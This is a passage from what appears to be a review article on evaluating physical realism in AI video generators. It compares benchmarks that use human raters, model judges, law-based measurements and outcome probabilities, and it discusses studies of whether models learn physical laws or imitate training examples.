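If a real ball rolls across 100 small squares of the picture, and the generated ball crosses 80 of these and 20 others, the overlap is 80/120, or 0.67. One measure ignores time, so a generated ball that starts two seconds late still scores 0.67. Another compares the regions moment by moment, so the late ball scores close to zero. A third accounts for the amount of movement, and a fourth is the average squared difference between pixels.

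*Physics-IQ Verified* (2026) corrected the reference videos and in June reported scores of 34.8 for Grok Video, 29.1 for Cosmos3-Nano and 25.3 for P-Video. All three models were much better at putting motion in the right place than at putting it in the right place at the right time. Grok Video scored 52.7 for place alone and 21.4 for place and time together, and P-Video scored 38.6 and 16.4. Some of this gap is inevitable, because matching both place and time is harder than matching place alone.

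The total score also depends on the prompts and the reference videos. With another version of the prompts, Cosmos3-Nano scored 23.3 instead of 29.1, a difference as large as the gap between it and Grok Video. With the uncorrected reference videos, it scored 31.2.

A more basic problem with pixel comparison is that one frame often allows several correct continuations. If a pencil balanced on its tip fell to the left in the real video, a perfectly simulated fall to the right would barely overlap with it. *PhyGround* (Lin, Akbari and colleagues, 2026) rejects pixel comparison for this reason, and adds that the total score does not show which law a video broke.

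### Judgments by people and models

Lin and colleagues instead had 459 people rate 2,000 videos, which eight generators had made from 250 prompts and opening frames. The raters scored each video from 1 (fully implausible) to 5 (fully plausible) on two to four of 13 laws of solids, liquids and light. They also rated how well the video matched its prompt, whether events came in a plausible order, and whether objects kept their appearance. The researchers then discarded the ratings of 107 people for problems such as giving everything the same score.

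In the results published in May 2026, Google's Veo 3.1 and the larger Wan2.2 model tied for first with 3.28, and LTX-2-19B came last with 2.56. Half of each score comes from the general ratings, so the scores don't measure physics alone.

The raters found contact between solid objects least convincing. Across the eight generators, momentum averaged 2.67 and collisions 2.68, compared with 2.81 for gravity, 2.97 for solid objects not passing through each other, and 3.24 for reflections and shadows. The momentum question covered only the direction objects move after a collision, so a rater could give full marks to a ball that bounced in the right direction at twice the right speed.

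Individual ratings were fairly noisy. Two people who rated the same pair of videos agreed on the better one 73% of the time, excluding ties. The ranking of generators was much more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.93 between the rankings from random halves of the raters.

Most of the prompts specify what should happen. One original prompt described only a ball rolling across a table, and the researchers added that it reaches the edge and falls off, because a video in which the ball stops on the table would bypass the test. But the benchmark then measures how well a generator depicts an outcome given in the prompt, which is easier than predicting one. As in the falling apple example, the video may merely follow the text.

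A prompt that states the outcome can also mislead the raters. One prompt describes a steel ball bearing that rolls into another, "both ceasing motion". People gave the collision in the resulting video 4.7 out of 5, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it 1, partly for violating the conservation of momentum. Lin and colleagues present this as an example of a model being too harsh, but Gemini's objection seems correct. If the second ball was at rest, the two could not both have stopped on impact, because the collision would have to conserve the first ball's momentum. The people may have rated how well the video matched the description.

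In other cases Gemini was clearly wrong. One video was supposed to show a player kicking a ball against a fence, but it contained neither a kick nor a bounce. People rated its momentum 1 out of 5, and Gemini rated it 5.

The instructions given to a model judge can affect its ratings more than the choice of video generator does. When the researchers added a short checklist to Gemini's instructions, with questions such as whether liquid appears from nowhere, its average rating for liquids rose from 1.86 to 3.29, while people gave the same videos 3.57. The best and worst generators were only 0.94 apart on liquids.

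Lin and colleagues also trained their own judge, PhyJudge-9B, on the human ratings. Its average ratings of videos from Veo 3.1, which they left out of its training, differed from people's by 3.3%, compared with 16.6% for Gemini. Because it learned to reproduce human ratings, it probably reproduces people's mistakes too, and it gave the ball bearings' collision 5 out of 5. Its weights are fixed, which is an advantage over closed models that a company can change between two evaluations.

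A score from 1 to 5 doesn't show when or how a video goes wrong. In *Physion-Eval*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026) asked 90 experts to mark the moment of each error, classify it and explain it, which produced 10,990 explanations. The videos came from five generators: Wan 2.2, Hailuo 2.3, Kling 2.5, Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast. Each generator received the first frame and a caption of a real video of a clear physical process, such as pouring or cutting.

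In the March 2026 results, 83.3% of the generated videos that showed the action from the outside contained at least one error that people could see. The figure was 93.5% for videos from the viewpoint of the person acting, which were mostly set in kitchens. A video in which a spoon briefly changes shape counts as much toward these percentages as one in which water flows upwards. The scenes were chosen for their physics, so the percentages might be lower for videos of someone talking to the camera.

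Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to flag about 74% of the outside views and 90% of the first-person views in which untrained viewers could readily see these errors. In the study by Lin and colleagues, its successor was too strict on average, while Claude Opus 4.7 was too lenient, so no single correction would fix all model judges. Developers still use them. In November 2026, *SPAR* used GPT-6 Sol to score videos for the hard prompts of another benchmark, VideoPhy-2.

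Some benchmarks include prompts for impossible physics. Lin and colleagues cite PhyWorldBench, which includes "anti-physics" prompts and uses a closed model as judge, and Impossible Videos, which has 260 prompts for scenes that break physical, biological or social laws. When a prompt says that a dropped apple rises, the video shows whether the generator followed the text or reproduced the falling motion in its training footage. Such prompts therefore measure how closely a generator follows instructions. A high score on them is not evidence of accurate physics, and averaging it with scores on ordinary prompts would hide this difference.

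### Measuring motion against a law

Many laws imply a relation that a program can check in the video, without a judge or reference film. If an object leaves the ground at 45° with speed v, it rises to a height H = v²/4g and lands at a distance R = v²/g. The ratio H/R is therefore 1/4, whatever the speed, the strength of gravity, the playback rate or the scale of the picture.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, built 40 tasks on such relations, from bouncing balls to melting ice, magnets and soap bubbles. Eight generators each received an opening image and a description of the experiment, and made four videos per task. Programs tracked the objects and calculated the error e in the relation. For most relations, the score is

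s = 1/(1 + |e|/a)

where a is the error that halves the score. For two pendulums of different lengths, for example, e is the relative error in the ratio (T₁/T₂)²/(L₁/L₂), which should be 1, and a is 0.20.

A vision-language model also rated each video's consistency, C, from 0 to 100. The total score is 0.15C + 0.85P, where P is the physics score, set to zero if C is below 80. A perfectly consistent video with no correct physics therefore scores 15.

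In the October 2026 results, ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 had the highest total, 57.76, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89. CogVideoX1.5-5B had the lowest, 18.81. On physics alone, Seedance scored 51.11 and CogVideoX1.5 scored 17.81. Seedance's average consistency was 98.25, so its videos were nearly always steady and readable even when the physics was wrong.

Free fall shows the same gap. An object falling from rest covers distances in the ratio 1:3:5 over three equal time intervals. All the falling-ball videos passed the consistency check, but their average physics score was 13.9. Collisions between two equal balls scored lower, at 5.4. MiniMax had the best physics score for collisions, 13.0, which a single video would get if its total momentum after the collision were wrong by about two thirds.

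High scores on some tasks mean little because the permitted error a is so large. Water expands by about 9% when it freezes, so ice in a straight-sided container should stand 1.09 times as high as the water did. The benchmark sets a to 1.0 for this task. If the ice in a video doesn't expand, e is 0.09 and the score is still 1/1.09, or 0.92. The task also scores whether the width stays the same, and if it does, the average of the two scores is 95.9 out of 100. None of the eight generators averaged more than that, so their scores of 72 to 96 are no evidence that they showed any expansion.

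Scoring for the reflection task is similarly lenient. An error of 90° in the angle of a reflected beam halves the score, so a beam that leaves the mirror 30° off course still gets 75% for its angle. All eight generators scored above 93 for water settling at equal levels in connected tubes, but a difference of a tenth of the picture's height lowers the score on the main measure by only 9%.

Very low scores can be misleading too. When floating ice that contains a stone melts, the water level should fall, because the stone displaces its own weight of water while it floats but only its own volume once it sinks. Every generator scored zero for physics on this task. But the benchmark usually assigns zero when the program can't determine the quantity it needs, which here includes a change in water level too small to measure. A zero can therefore reflect either wrong physics or a failure to measure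 it. Videos also failed before physics was considered, with only 56.9% of those for the ten hardest tasks passing the consistency check.

To check the programs, Gao and colleagues ran them on 480 simple animations drawn to obey the laws, which scored 97.53 on average. For pairs of generated videos of the same task, the programs' scores matched one person's ordering 51.6% of the time, counting ties. A second person matched that ordering 56.6% of the time, and a model judging the videos directly matched it 43.4%. Human ordering is a weak standard, because people can't reliably see whether H/R is a quarter.

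In September 2026, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, extended the test with two falling balls to eight kinds of motion. Each scene contains two objects that obey the same law under slightly different conditions, such as blocks of different mass on identical ramps. Mass does not affect how fast they slide, so they should arrive together. If F₁ and F₂ are two quantities that the law makes equal, the score is

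S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂|/(|F₁| + |F₂|)

For example, blocks that arrive after 20 and 30 frames score 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. For projectiles and collisions, the score is the share of scenes in which the correct object travels farther.

The researchers filmed the experiments, erased the hands and release mechanisms from the first frame, and gave the edited frame and a description to six generators. They also altered the backgrounds of some frames, which brought the total to 529 scenes. Real footage scored between 0.88 and 1.00 depending on the law, so tracking errors can't explain much lower scores. The larger Wan2.2 had the highest average, 0.419, and the two-billion-parameter version of Cosmos-Predict2.5 had the lowest, 0.148. Despite these differences, all six scored about 0.8 on VBench, a widely used benchmark of visual quality.

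Collisions were again the worst case. In these scenes, two balls roll down a ramp and hit wooden blocks, and the ball released from higher up should push its block farther. The best generator got this right 7.4% of the time. A random guess about which block moves farther would be right about 50% of the time, so the typical error can't be swapping the two. In the examples the researchers describe, both blocks travel the same distance, or the balls jump onto the blocks and barely move them.

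A generator that made both objects move identically would get full marks for the sliding blocks. It would also score at least 0.93 when a solid and a hollow cylinder roll down a ramp, because their correct times differ by at most about 15%. But it would score zero for collisions and projectiles, where one object has to go farther. Google's Gemini Omni Flash scored 0.852 for sliding, 0.784 for rolling, 0.148 for projectiles and 0.054 for collisions, and the larger Wan2.2 showed a similar pattern. Veo 3.1 fits this pattern less well because it scored only 0.387 for sliding. At least for Gemini Omni Flash and Wan2.2, the high sliding and rolling scores may come more from copying one object's motion than from modelling friction or inertia.

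Many of the low scores come from videos in which the basic event never happened. Thozhiyoor and colleagues say in one place that they removed videos without the expected direction of motion, and in another that they gave them zero. The scores fit the second description. The small Cosmos model averaged 0.044 for rolling cylinders, and in the example shown, neither cylinder moves. If both had reached the bottom, a score that low would require the ratio of their times to be wrong by a factor of about 44.

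The same study also tested whether vision-language models could tell correct scenes from simulated ones that break the law. Gemini 3 Flash was right 66.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 54.5%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Model judges therefore can't easily replace measurement for errors that appear only when two objects are compared. *PVBench* (October 2026) combines the two methods. It uses quantities that a program can calculate for most of its 25 physical criteria, and a model for those that are hard to quantify.

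### Counting outcomes over many videos

A tossed coin can land on either side, so no single video can be wrong about the result. But if a generator shows heads in 45 of 50 videos of the same toss, it has the wrong probabilities. *PAWBench* (Pu, Zhuo and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with 50 scenes and 11 generators. Each generator made 50 videos of every scene from the same picture and prompt, and Gemini 3.5 Flash recorded how each video ended.

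In half of the scenes, such as coins and spinning wheels, symmetry or calculation gives the correct probabilities q. The error is the total variation distance between q and the observed shares p:

½ Σ |p(y) − q(y)| × 100

where the sum covers every outcome y. A fair coin that lands on heads in 70% of videos has an error of ½(0.2 + 0.2) × 100 = 20, and one that always lands on heads has an error of 50. The other scenes, such as a bottle flip, have known possible outcomes but no reliable probabilities. For these the score is coverage, the share of possible outcomes that appear at least once.

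The average error was 31.2, ranging from 20.5 for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super to 43.1 for Alibaba's HappyHorse. Chance alone would produce some error in 50 videos, but in simulations with the correct probabilities, the average stayed below 9.22 in 99% of runs. Coverage ranged from 41.8% for Veo 3.1 Fast to 71.7% for LTX-2.3.

These averages leave out many failures. A scene counts only if at least 20 of its 50 videos have a readable ending, and only 24% of LTX-2.3's scenes with known probabilities met this condition. The judge also introduces error, since it agreed with people on 81.3% of the videos whose endings both found clear. The scores measure only the final outcome, so a model could score well on coin flips even if the coins passed through the table, as long as half of them landed on heads.

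The probability of each outcome should depend on the physical scene. A pencil standing upright on its tip should fall left or right equally often, while one that leans left should always fall left. In videos from Wan2.2, the leaning pencil fell left only about 59% of the time. In other scenes, text in the picture or prompt shifted the results even though it could not have affected the motion.

Pu and colleagues then trained five versions of Wan2.2 on pencil videos with different shares of left falls. When 80% of the training videos showed left falls, the leaning pencil always fell left, but the upright pencil also fell left about 98% of the time. With 20%, the upright pencil came closer to an even split, but the leaning pencil fell left only half the time. None of the five versions got both scenes right. The share of left falls in training changed how often the versions showed each outcome,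 but it did not teach them to respond correctly to the pencil's angle.

Naming the desired outcome in the prompt was not a reliable fix either. When told exactly how each video should end, four generators produced that ending in only 38% to 58% of cases. This matters for the prompts in the human study because a stated outcome makes the task easier, but a generator can still fail to show it.

### Rankings and progress

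The benchmarks overlap in only some of the generators they test. In this selection, higher is better except in the last column.

| Generator | Lin and colleagues, May 2026 (1 to 5) | Thozhiyoor and colleagues, September 2026 (0 to 1) | Gao and colleagues, October 2026 (physics only, 0 to 100) | Pu and colleagues, August 2026 (error in probabilities) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.5 | – | – | 51.1 | – |
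| MiniMax H3 | – | – | 49.1 | 24.2 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | – | – | 35.4 | 20.5 |
| Wan2.2, larger model | 3.28 | 0.419 | 33.1 | 26.3 (size not stated) |
| Veo 3.1 | 3.28 | 0.379 | – | 35.4 (Fast version) |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5, 14 billion parameters | 2.91 | 0.199 | – | – |
| Wan2.2, 5 billion parameters | 2.63 | 0.205 | – | – |
| LingBot-Video | – | – | 25.8 | 41.8 |

Some of the disagreements arise because the tests cover different materials. Veo 3.1 and the larger Wan2.2 tied in the human ratings because Veo did better on liquids (3.65 against 3.18) and Wan did better on solids (3.23 against 3.12). The tests with paired objects contain no liquids, so Wan scores higher on them.

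Other differences reflect what the researchers chose to measure. MiniMax H3 was well ahead of Cosmos 3 Super on physical relations but slightly behind on probabilities. The weights within a single benchmark also affect the ranking. Cosmos 3 Super came third in Gao and colleagues' total score, but a version of Wan2.2 called VBVR overtook it on physics alone, with 37.5, because its videos failed the consistency check more often.

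The methods agree most about collisions, which got some of the lowest ratings from people and scored near the bottom in both sets of measurements. They agree less about light. Human raters found reflections and shadows the most convincing, but on the measured task, in which four beams meet a water surface, the average physics score was only 18.4. Viewers notice a missing reflection more easily than a beam at the wrong angle.

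Whether generators have improved over time is harder to establish, because each benchmark is new and few include two generations of the same model. The clearest comparison comes from Pu and colleagues. From Wan2.2 to Wan2.7, the share of scenes with known probabilities that had enough readable endings rose from 64% to 92%, but the average error stayed at 26.3. From LTX-2.3 to LTX-2.5, the share rose from 24% to 60%, while the error went from 30.1 to 30.2. Coverage fell in both families, from 63.4% to 50.0% for Wan and from 71.7% to 57.4% for LTX. The newer versions complete the event more often, but their outcome probabilities are no more accurate and their outcomes are less varied. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer versions' averages include scenes for which the older versions produced too few readable endings.

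Human ratings rose slightly, from 2.56 for LTX-2 to 2.69 for LTX-2.3. The gain from Cosmos-Predict2.5 to Cosmos 3 looks larger. In the tests by Begiristain and colleagues described earlier, Cosmos 3 Super succeeded about twice as often as the 14-billion-parameter Cosmos-Predict2.5.

Larger models do better on average but not on every law. In the tests with paired objects, increasing Wan2.2 from 5 to 14 billion parameters raised its average score from 0.205 to 0.419, with large gains for falling, bouncing and sliding, but its collision score fell from 0.067 to 0.017. Making Cosmos-Predict2.5 seven times as large raised its average only from 0.148 to 0.199, and its scores for bouncing and collisions fell.

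## Whether video models learn laws or imitate similar examples

Suppose a video generator trains on clips of a ball rolling without friction at speeds between 1 and 4 metres per second. It then receives three frames of a ball rolling at 6. By the law of inertia, the ball should continue at 6. But another rule fits the training clips equally well:

later speed = min(initial speed, 4)

Under this rule, any ball faster than 4 slows down to 4. The two rules agree on every clip in the training range, so a million more clips between 1 and 4 would not distinguish them. The model's prediction at 6 depends on its inductive bias, the way a learning method tends to extend limited data to new cases. A model that has only fitted the observed motion can be exact between 1 and 4 but off by 2 at 6.

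Tests of a finished video generator can't easily show whether it learned physical laws or imitates similar examples, because outsiders don't know which clips it was trained on. If it generates a ball that moves correctly, the motion may closely match one of those clips. Researchers therefore train their own models on data whose range they control.

### Balls in a simulated world

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues built a two-dimensional world with known laws. It contained a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball launched horizontally and falling under gravity. All balls had the same density, so a ball's size determined its mass.

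The researchers trained generators from scratch on 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos of 32 frames each. The generators had between 22.5 and 310 million parameters. Each one received the first three frames of a new video, which are enough to work out the speed, and produced the rest. A program then located the balls by colour and calculated the average of

|v − v̂|

over all balls and frames, where v is the velocity in the generated video and v̂ the correct one. Even the simulator's own videos had an error of 0.010 for constant motion, because measuring speed from pixels is imprecise.

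Within the training range, the generators came close to this limit. For constant motion, the smallest generator had an error of 0.022 with 30,000 videos, and the 310-million-parameter one had an error of 0.012 with 3 million. When the balls had speeds or sizes outside that range, the larger generator's error rose to 0.427, about 36 times as high.

More data didn't reliably help outside the training range. A generator with 89.5 million parameters had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 as the number of videos grew from 30,000 to 3 million. Increasing the size to 456 million parameters brought no improvement. As the two rules for the rolling ball suggest, extra videos from the same range contain no evidence about what happens beyond it. A larger model could in principle have had a better inductive bias, but this one did not.

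The generators did much better when the test scenes recombined familiar objects. Kang and colleagues tested this with PHYRE, a simulator in which balls, bars, jars and other objects fall and collide. Each scene contained a red ball and four of eight types of object, giving 70 possible combinations. They reserved 10 combinations for testing, and people judged whether the generated videos looked physically implausible.

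| Combinations in training | Training videos | Parameters | Implausible videos, familiar combinations | Implausible videos, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.6 million | 456 million | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3 million | 456 million | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 6 million | 456 million | 2% | 10% |
| 60 | 6 million | 89.5 million | 3% | 24% |

The six combinations in the smallest training set included every kind of interaction between two objects. A model that had learned how each pair interacts might have generated plausible videos of new groups of four, but two thirds of the videos from the model trained on this set were implausible.

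Kang and colleagues conclude that developers should increase the variety of combinations, not just the number of videos. Their table doesn't fully establish this, because both rose tenfold together. But the tests with constant motion support their conclusion, since training on a hundred times as many videos from the same range brought no reliable gain outside it.

### Copying the nearest example

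The generators' behavior was clearer in tests that left a gap in the training speeds. In one version, the balls in the training videos moved at either 1.0 to 1.25 or 3.75 to 4.0, in the simulator's units. When the first three frames showed a ball at a speed between these ranges, the generated ball tended to speed up or slow down towards one of them. With a narrower gap, the generator handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Restoring some of the missing speeds also helped, even though the total number of videos stayed the same.

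Collisions followed the same pattern. The generator was accurate for pairs of starting speeds it had never trained on, as long as training examples surrounded them, but it made large errors beyond the outer edge of those examples. Its accuracy therefore depended on how close a case was to the training data, even though the same law applied to every case.

Kang and colleagues call this case-based generalization, meaning that the model imitates the most similar training example. In another test, they trained a generator on balls moving right at speeds of 2.5 to 4.0 and gave it slower balls. The generated balls moved right but too fast. They then added mirror images of the training videos, so that balls moved in both directions. A slow ball that started moving right sometimes reversed and went left. A slow ball barely moves in three frames, which may be why the generator sometimes matched it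 to a video of a ball moving the other way.

They also tested which features determine how the generator matches a new case to its training examples. In one training set, every ball was red and every square was blue. The test videos began with a blue ball or a red square. In all 1,400 cases, the blue ball turned into a square or the red square turned into a ball. The training videos fit both the rule that objects keep their shape and the rule that red objects are balls. The generator followed the second rule, which fails for red squares.

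Comparisons between pairs of features ranked colour as the most influential, followed by size, velocity and shape. In all 202 tests of colour against size, the object kept its colour and changed its size. The ranking may depend on the values tested, such as sizes of 0.7 and 1.4 and speeds of 1.0 and 4.0. It may also partly reflect how many pixels each feature affects. Changing the colour alters the whole object, whereas changing a square to a circle of the same width leaves 79% of its area filled.

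Imitation of this kind can still produce new events. In one training set, each video showed either a blue square moving while a red ball stood still, or the ball bouncing off a wall while the square stood still. A generator trained on these videos could show both objects moving at once. Another generator, trained on videos of balls colliding and separate videos of a ball bouncing off a wall, correctly showed a bounce following a collision near a wall. The generators evidently copied parts of videos and combined them.

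Other errors came from limited image resolution. If a ball is almost exactly as wide as a gap, the difference may be smaller than a pixel, so the opening frame doesn't show whether the ball will pass through. Even a model that had learned the correct law would have to guess. Sharper images would help with these errors, but not with errors on balls moving at unfamiliar speeds.

These generators were small and trained only on simple simulated scenes. A commercial generator has a much wider training distribution, which probably covers most everyday speeds. Its errors with ordinary collisions therefore need an explanation other than extrapolation. The pencil experiments by Pu and colleagues suggest that imitation could contribute to some of those errors too.

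### Later models that handled new cases

*ViDecide* (2026) tested video generators on puzzles larger than any in their training and found that their success can depend on the order in which they produce frames. In Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes to marked places, the test puzzles had four or five boxes, compared with at most three in training. In FlowFree, where a player connects dots of the same colour on a grid, the test boards were 9×9, compared with at most 8×8 in training.

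Generators that produced each frame from the earlier ones solved 32% to 51% of these puzzles, while generators that produced all frames together, with each frame also depending on later ones, solved almost none. The solutions on the larger FlowFree boards were longer than any training video, yet the generated videos still stopped right after the board was solved.

This gives some support to Wang and colleagues' concern about generators that use later frames, at least when the models are imperfect. The generators that Kang and colleagues trained also processed all frames together, which might explain part of their failure. The evidence is indirect, though, because a puzzle has a few discrete moves that repeat, and following them on a larger board doesn't require a model to extend a continuous quantity such as speed.

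Another approach keeps an explicit three-dimensional representation of the scene instead of predicting pictures directly. *Learning 3D-Gaussian Simulators from RGB Videos* (2025) presents 3DGSim, which learns to do this from video. It was trained only on videos of single objects hitting the ground, but it still produced stable motion and realistic collisions when the researchers removed the ground or added more objects.

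In the same study, the researchers made similar edits to pictures given to CosmosFT, a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos. With the ground removed, objects often stayed in the air, and multiple objects merged into one before touching. The comparison favours 3DGSim somewhat, because the researchers could edit its state directly, while CosmosFT had to infer from a picture that the ground was gone. But it shows that the way a model represents a scene affects how it applies what it has learned to new situations.

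### Planetary orbits and Newton's law

Two tests of whether a model has learned a law are whether it can extrapolate and whether it can use the law for a different task. Johannes Kepler accurately described planetary orbits as ellipses, but Isaac Newton's theory explained them by a force that also accounts for falling objects and tides. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model that predicts orbits as accurately as Kepler did has learned Newton's force.

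They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the sun and planets at intervals of a week or six months. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. Its predictions on new solar systems had an R² (the share of the variation they account for) above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

Next they trained the same network further to output the force on each planet, given by

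F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant, m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces as examples. A network whose internal calculations already used the force should have needed few examples, but its predictions were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, the researchers applied symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the network's predicted forces. They repeated this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. They recovered Newton's law every time from a comparison model that received the true state, including the masses.

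Part of this comparison is unfair to the transformer. A planet's path hardly depends on the planet's own mass, just as light and heavy objects fall together, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The only trace of the mass in the recorded positions would be a slight wobble of the sun. For a planet like Jupiter, the wobble is about 0.005 times the distance from the earth to the sun, but the researchers had rounded positions to steps of about 0.014 times that distance, so the transformer lacked information that the comparison model had. The missing information can't explain everything, however, because some of the formulas leave out the distance r, which was available from the positions.

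Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They trained networks to predict legal moves and then retrained one to output the whole board. The boards it produced were often wrong in places, but they frequently had the same legal moves as the true board. The network seemed to have kept as much of the state as it needed for its original task. A model can likewise predict an orbit without computing the force, by fitting an ellipse to the earlier positions and continuing along it.

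### When a model does recover the force

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the transformer received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring bins were no more alike than those for distant ones, so the network had to learn which bins were close together from its training examples, and it did so only roughly. When Liu and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates from the trained network's representations of the bins, they got an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit broke up into four blurred clouds. The network could hardly calculate distances from positions represented this badly.

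One fix is to supply the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of bins. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and got worse predictions. Liu and colleagues found that small errors accumulated during a rollout until the planet fell into the sun or flew away. They corrected this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

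The network still didn't represent the force accurately. Liu and colleagues looked for it with a linear readout, a weighted sum of a network's internal values. The best readout of the force had an R² of about 0.9 when the network's input was 100 earlier positions, and about 0.999 when it was only the two latest.

Two positions are enough because of how Newton's laws work over a short interval Δ:

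r(t + Δ) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δ) + Δ²·a(t)

Here r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration, the force divided by the mass. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network that receives only two positions must work out this bend from the planet's position. With a long history, it can instead fit the ellipse. Readouts of the ellipse's dimensions and orientation had an R² of about 0.998 with 100 positions and about 0.9 with two.

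The networks with long histories also made better predictions, because fitting a whole curve averages out noise. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the model that represents Kepler's ellipses over the one that represents Newton's force. The difference should matter if something such as a passing star disturbs the orbit, since the path would no longer be an ellipse. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based model would do better in unfamiliar cases.

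Their result is also weaker than passing the test by Vafa and colleagues would be. They didn't test whether the network could apply the force to a new task, and all their simulated suns had the same mass, so the acceleration depended only on position. They also chose a history of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Someone studying an unknown system wouldn't know how much history to allow.

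Other designs build in more of the physics. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026) contrasts general sequence models with graph models, which represent each body separately and calculate a force for every pair. Researchers can recover the force law from the graph models. But built-in assumptions that are wrong or too rigid can hide the effect a scientist hopes to find, according to the review.

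A claim to have recovered a law may also mean less than it seems. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a model trained on simulated positions and velocities whose internal frequencies f match the size a of each orbit almost perfectly according to Kepler's rule

f ∝ a^(−3/2)

The fitted exponent was −1.4991. But any model that reproduces each orbit's period correctly will show this relation, because the simulated orbits obey it. Even a table of every orbit's period would pass the test, without containing a rule that connects them. The result shows that the model learned the periods of these orbits very accurately. Finding out whether it learned the rule would require testing it on orbits much larger or smaller than those in its training.

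### Physical information inside video generators

Several researchers have applied linear readouts to video models, with more encouraging results than the extrapolation tests. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) examined three generators: the 1.3-billion-parameter version of Wan and the two-billion-parameter versions of CogVideoX and LTX. They used pairs of videos, one possible and one impossible, for example because an object vanished behind a screen.

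A generator normally starts from noise and ends with a video, so it has no internal states for a video that someone else made. Esmati and colleagues obtained them by running the process backwards. They compressed the video and followed the generator's predicted direction towards noise in 100 small steps, recording the output of every block of the network. They then fitted a readout

score = w·h + b

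where h is the recorded state, and the weights w and the constant b come from training on 60% of the videos. A positive score could stand for "possible" and a negative one for "impossible". The researchers tested the readout on the remaining videos.

Averaged over all blocks, the readouts were right 81.27% of the time for Wan and 71.36% of the time for one version of the encoder V-JEPA 2. All three generators scored higher than the four encoders. Readouts from the compressed videos scored 50%, the same as guessing. The compressed videos must have contained the information in some form, since the generator received nothing else, but a weighted sum could extract it only after the generator had processed them.

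Esmati and colleagues also used the readouts to recover the starting position and speed of launched balls in Kang and colleagues' simulated videos. For position, R² was at least 0.99 for all three generators. For speed, it was 0.88 for Wan and at least 0.99 for the other two.

A second study from June 2026, *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* by Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, casts doubt on the ranking. They compared linear readouts with attentive probes, which are more powerful readouts that can relate different moments of a video to each other. They used two sets of videos with strict scoring rules. In IntPhys2, the readout must score both possible versions of a scene higher than both impossible ones, which random scores would achieve one time in six. In Minimal Video Pairs, it must classify both videos of a pair correctly, which random guesses would achieve one time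 in four.

| Model | IntPhys2, linear | IntPhys2, attentive | Minimal Video Pairs, linear | Minimal Video Pairs, attentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 48.4% | 64.7% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| VideoMAE | 31.4% | 73.9% | 35.8% | 91.9% |
| LTX-Video | 49.7% | 48.4% | 50.2% | 83.0% |

The generator LTX-Video did slightly better than the two encoders with linear readouts, which agrees with Esmati and colleagues, but it came last with attentive readouts. The IntPhys2 figures are uncertain because the test included only 51 scenes and the attentive results varied by several percentage points between training runs. But the large gains on Minimal Video Pairs show that a linear readout can miss most of the accessible information, so a low linear score may mean only that a model stores the information in a more complicated form.

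The first study's comparison also depends on averaging over all blocks, which penalises a model that concentrates the information in a few of them. Neither study therefore settles whether generators contain more physical information than encoders such as V-JEPA. Both show that generators contain a good deal of it, even though their videos often break the same physical laws.

### Why readable information may not control the output

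These results are compatible with the failures on unfamiliar speeds. A generator given three frames of a ball moving at 6 could represent the speed correctly in an early block, where a readout would recover it. If later blocks then match the ball to training examples moving at 4, the video will show the wrong speed. The researchers train the readout themselves, so its success doesn't show that any later part of the network uses the same information.

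Judging a complete video is also easier than producing one. In the plausibility tests, the generator received the whole clip, including the moment when an object vanished, so its internal state could reflect an unusual change without containing a prediction of what should have happened. The speed of a launched ball is likewise visible in the opening frames. Recovering it shows that the generator measured the motion, which is only the first step in continuing it correctly.

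To find out which blocks affect the generated video, Esmati and colleagues added noise to the output of one block at a time and measured how much less plausible the resulting video was, according to their readouts. In Wan, the readouts worked best at block 22 of 30, but noise did the most damage in the early blocks, especially around blocks 3 to 5. Noise in an early block disrupts every block after it, so this result doesn't show precisely where the generator calculates physics.

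They also ran the process backwards in 20 steps instead of 100. The recovered noise still reproduced the original video with only a mild loss of quality, but the readout's accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. The generator could thus reproduce a possible video even when its internal states contained almost no readable sign that the video was possible.

Changing a physical quantity inside a network is also harder than reading it. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that speed and acceleration were readable from the early layers of video encoders, while the direction of motion became readable only at middle depth. To change the direction that a readout recovered, they had to alter dozens of independent components of the internal state together. A single linear readout may therefore find only one of the many components that represent a quantity.

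Yuan, Pizzati and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Intuitive Physics Understanding in Video Diffusion Models via Likelihood Preference*, compare the likelihoods that a generator assigns to physically valid and impossible videos. This test relies less on added readouts because it uses the generator's own probabilities, and it does not require generated videos to look good. But it shares one limitation with the readouts, since a generator that assigns a low likelihood to an impossible video it is given may still fail to produce a correct one.

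### Further training on physics

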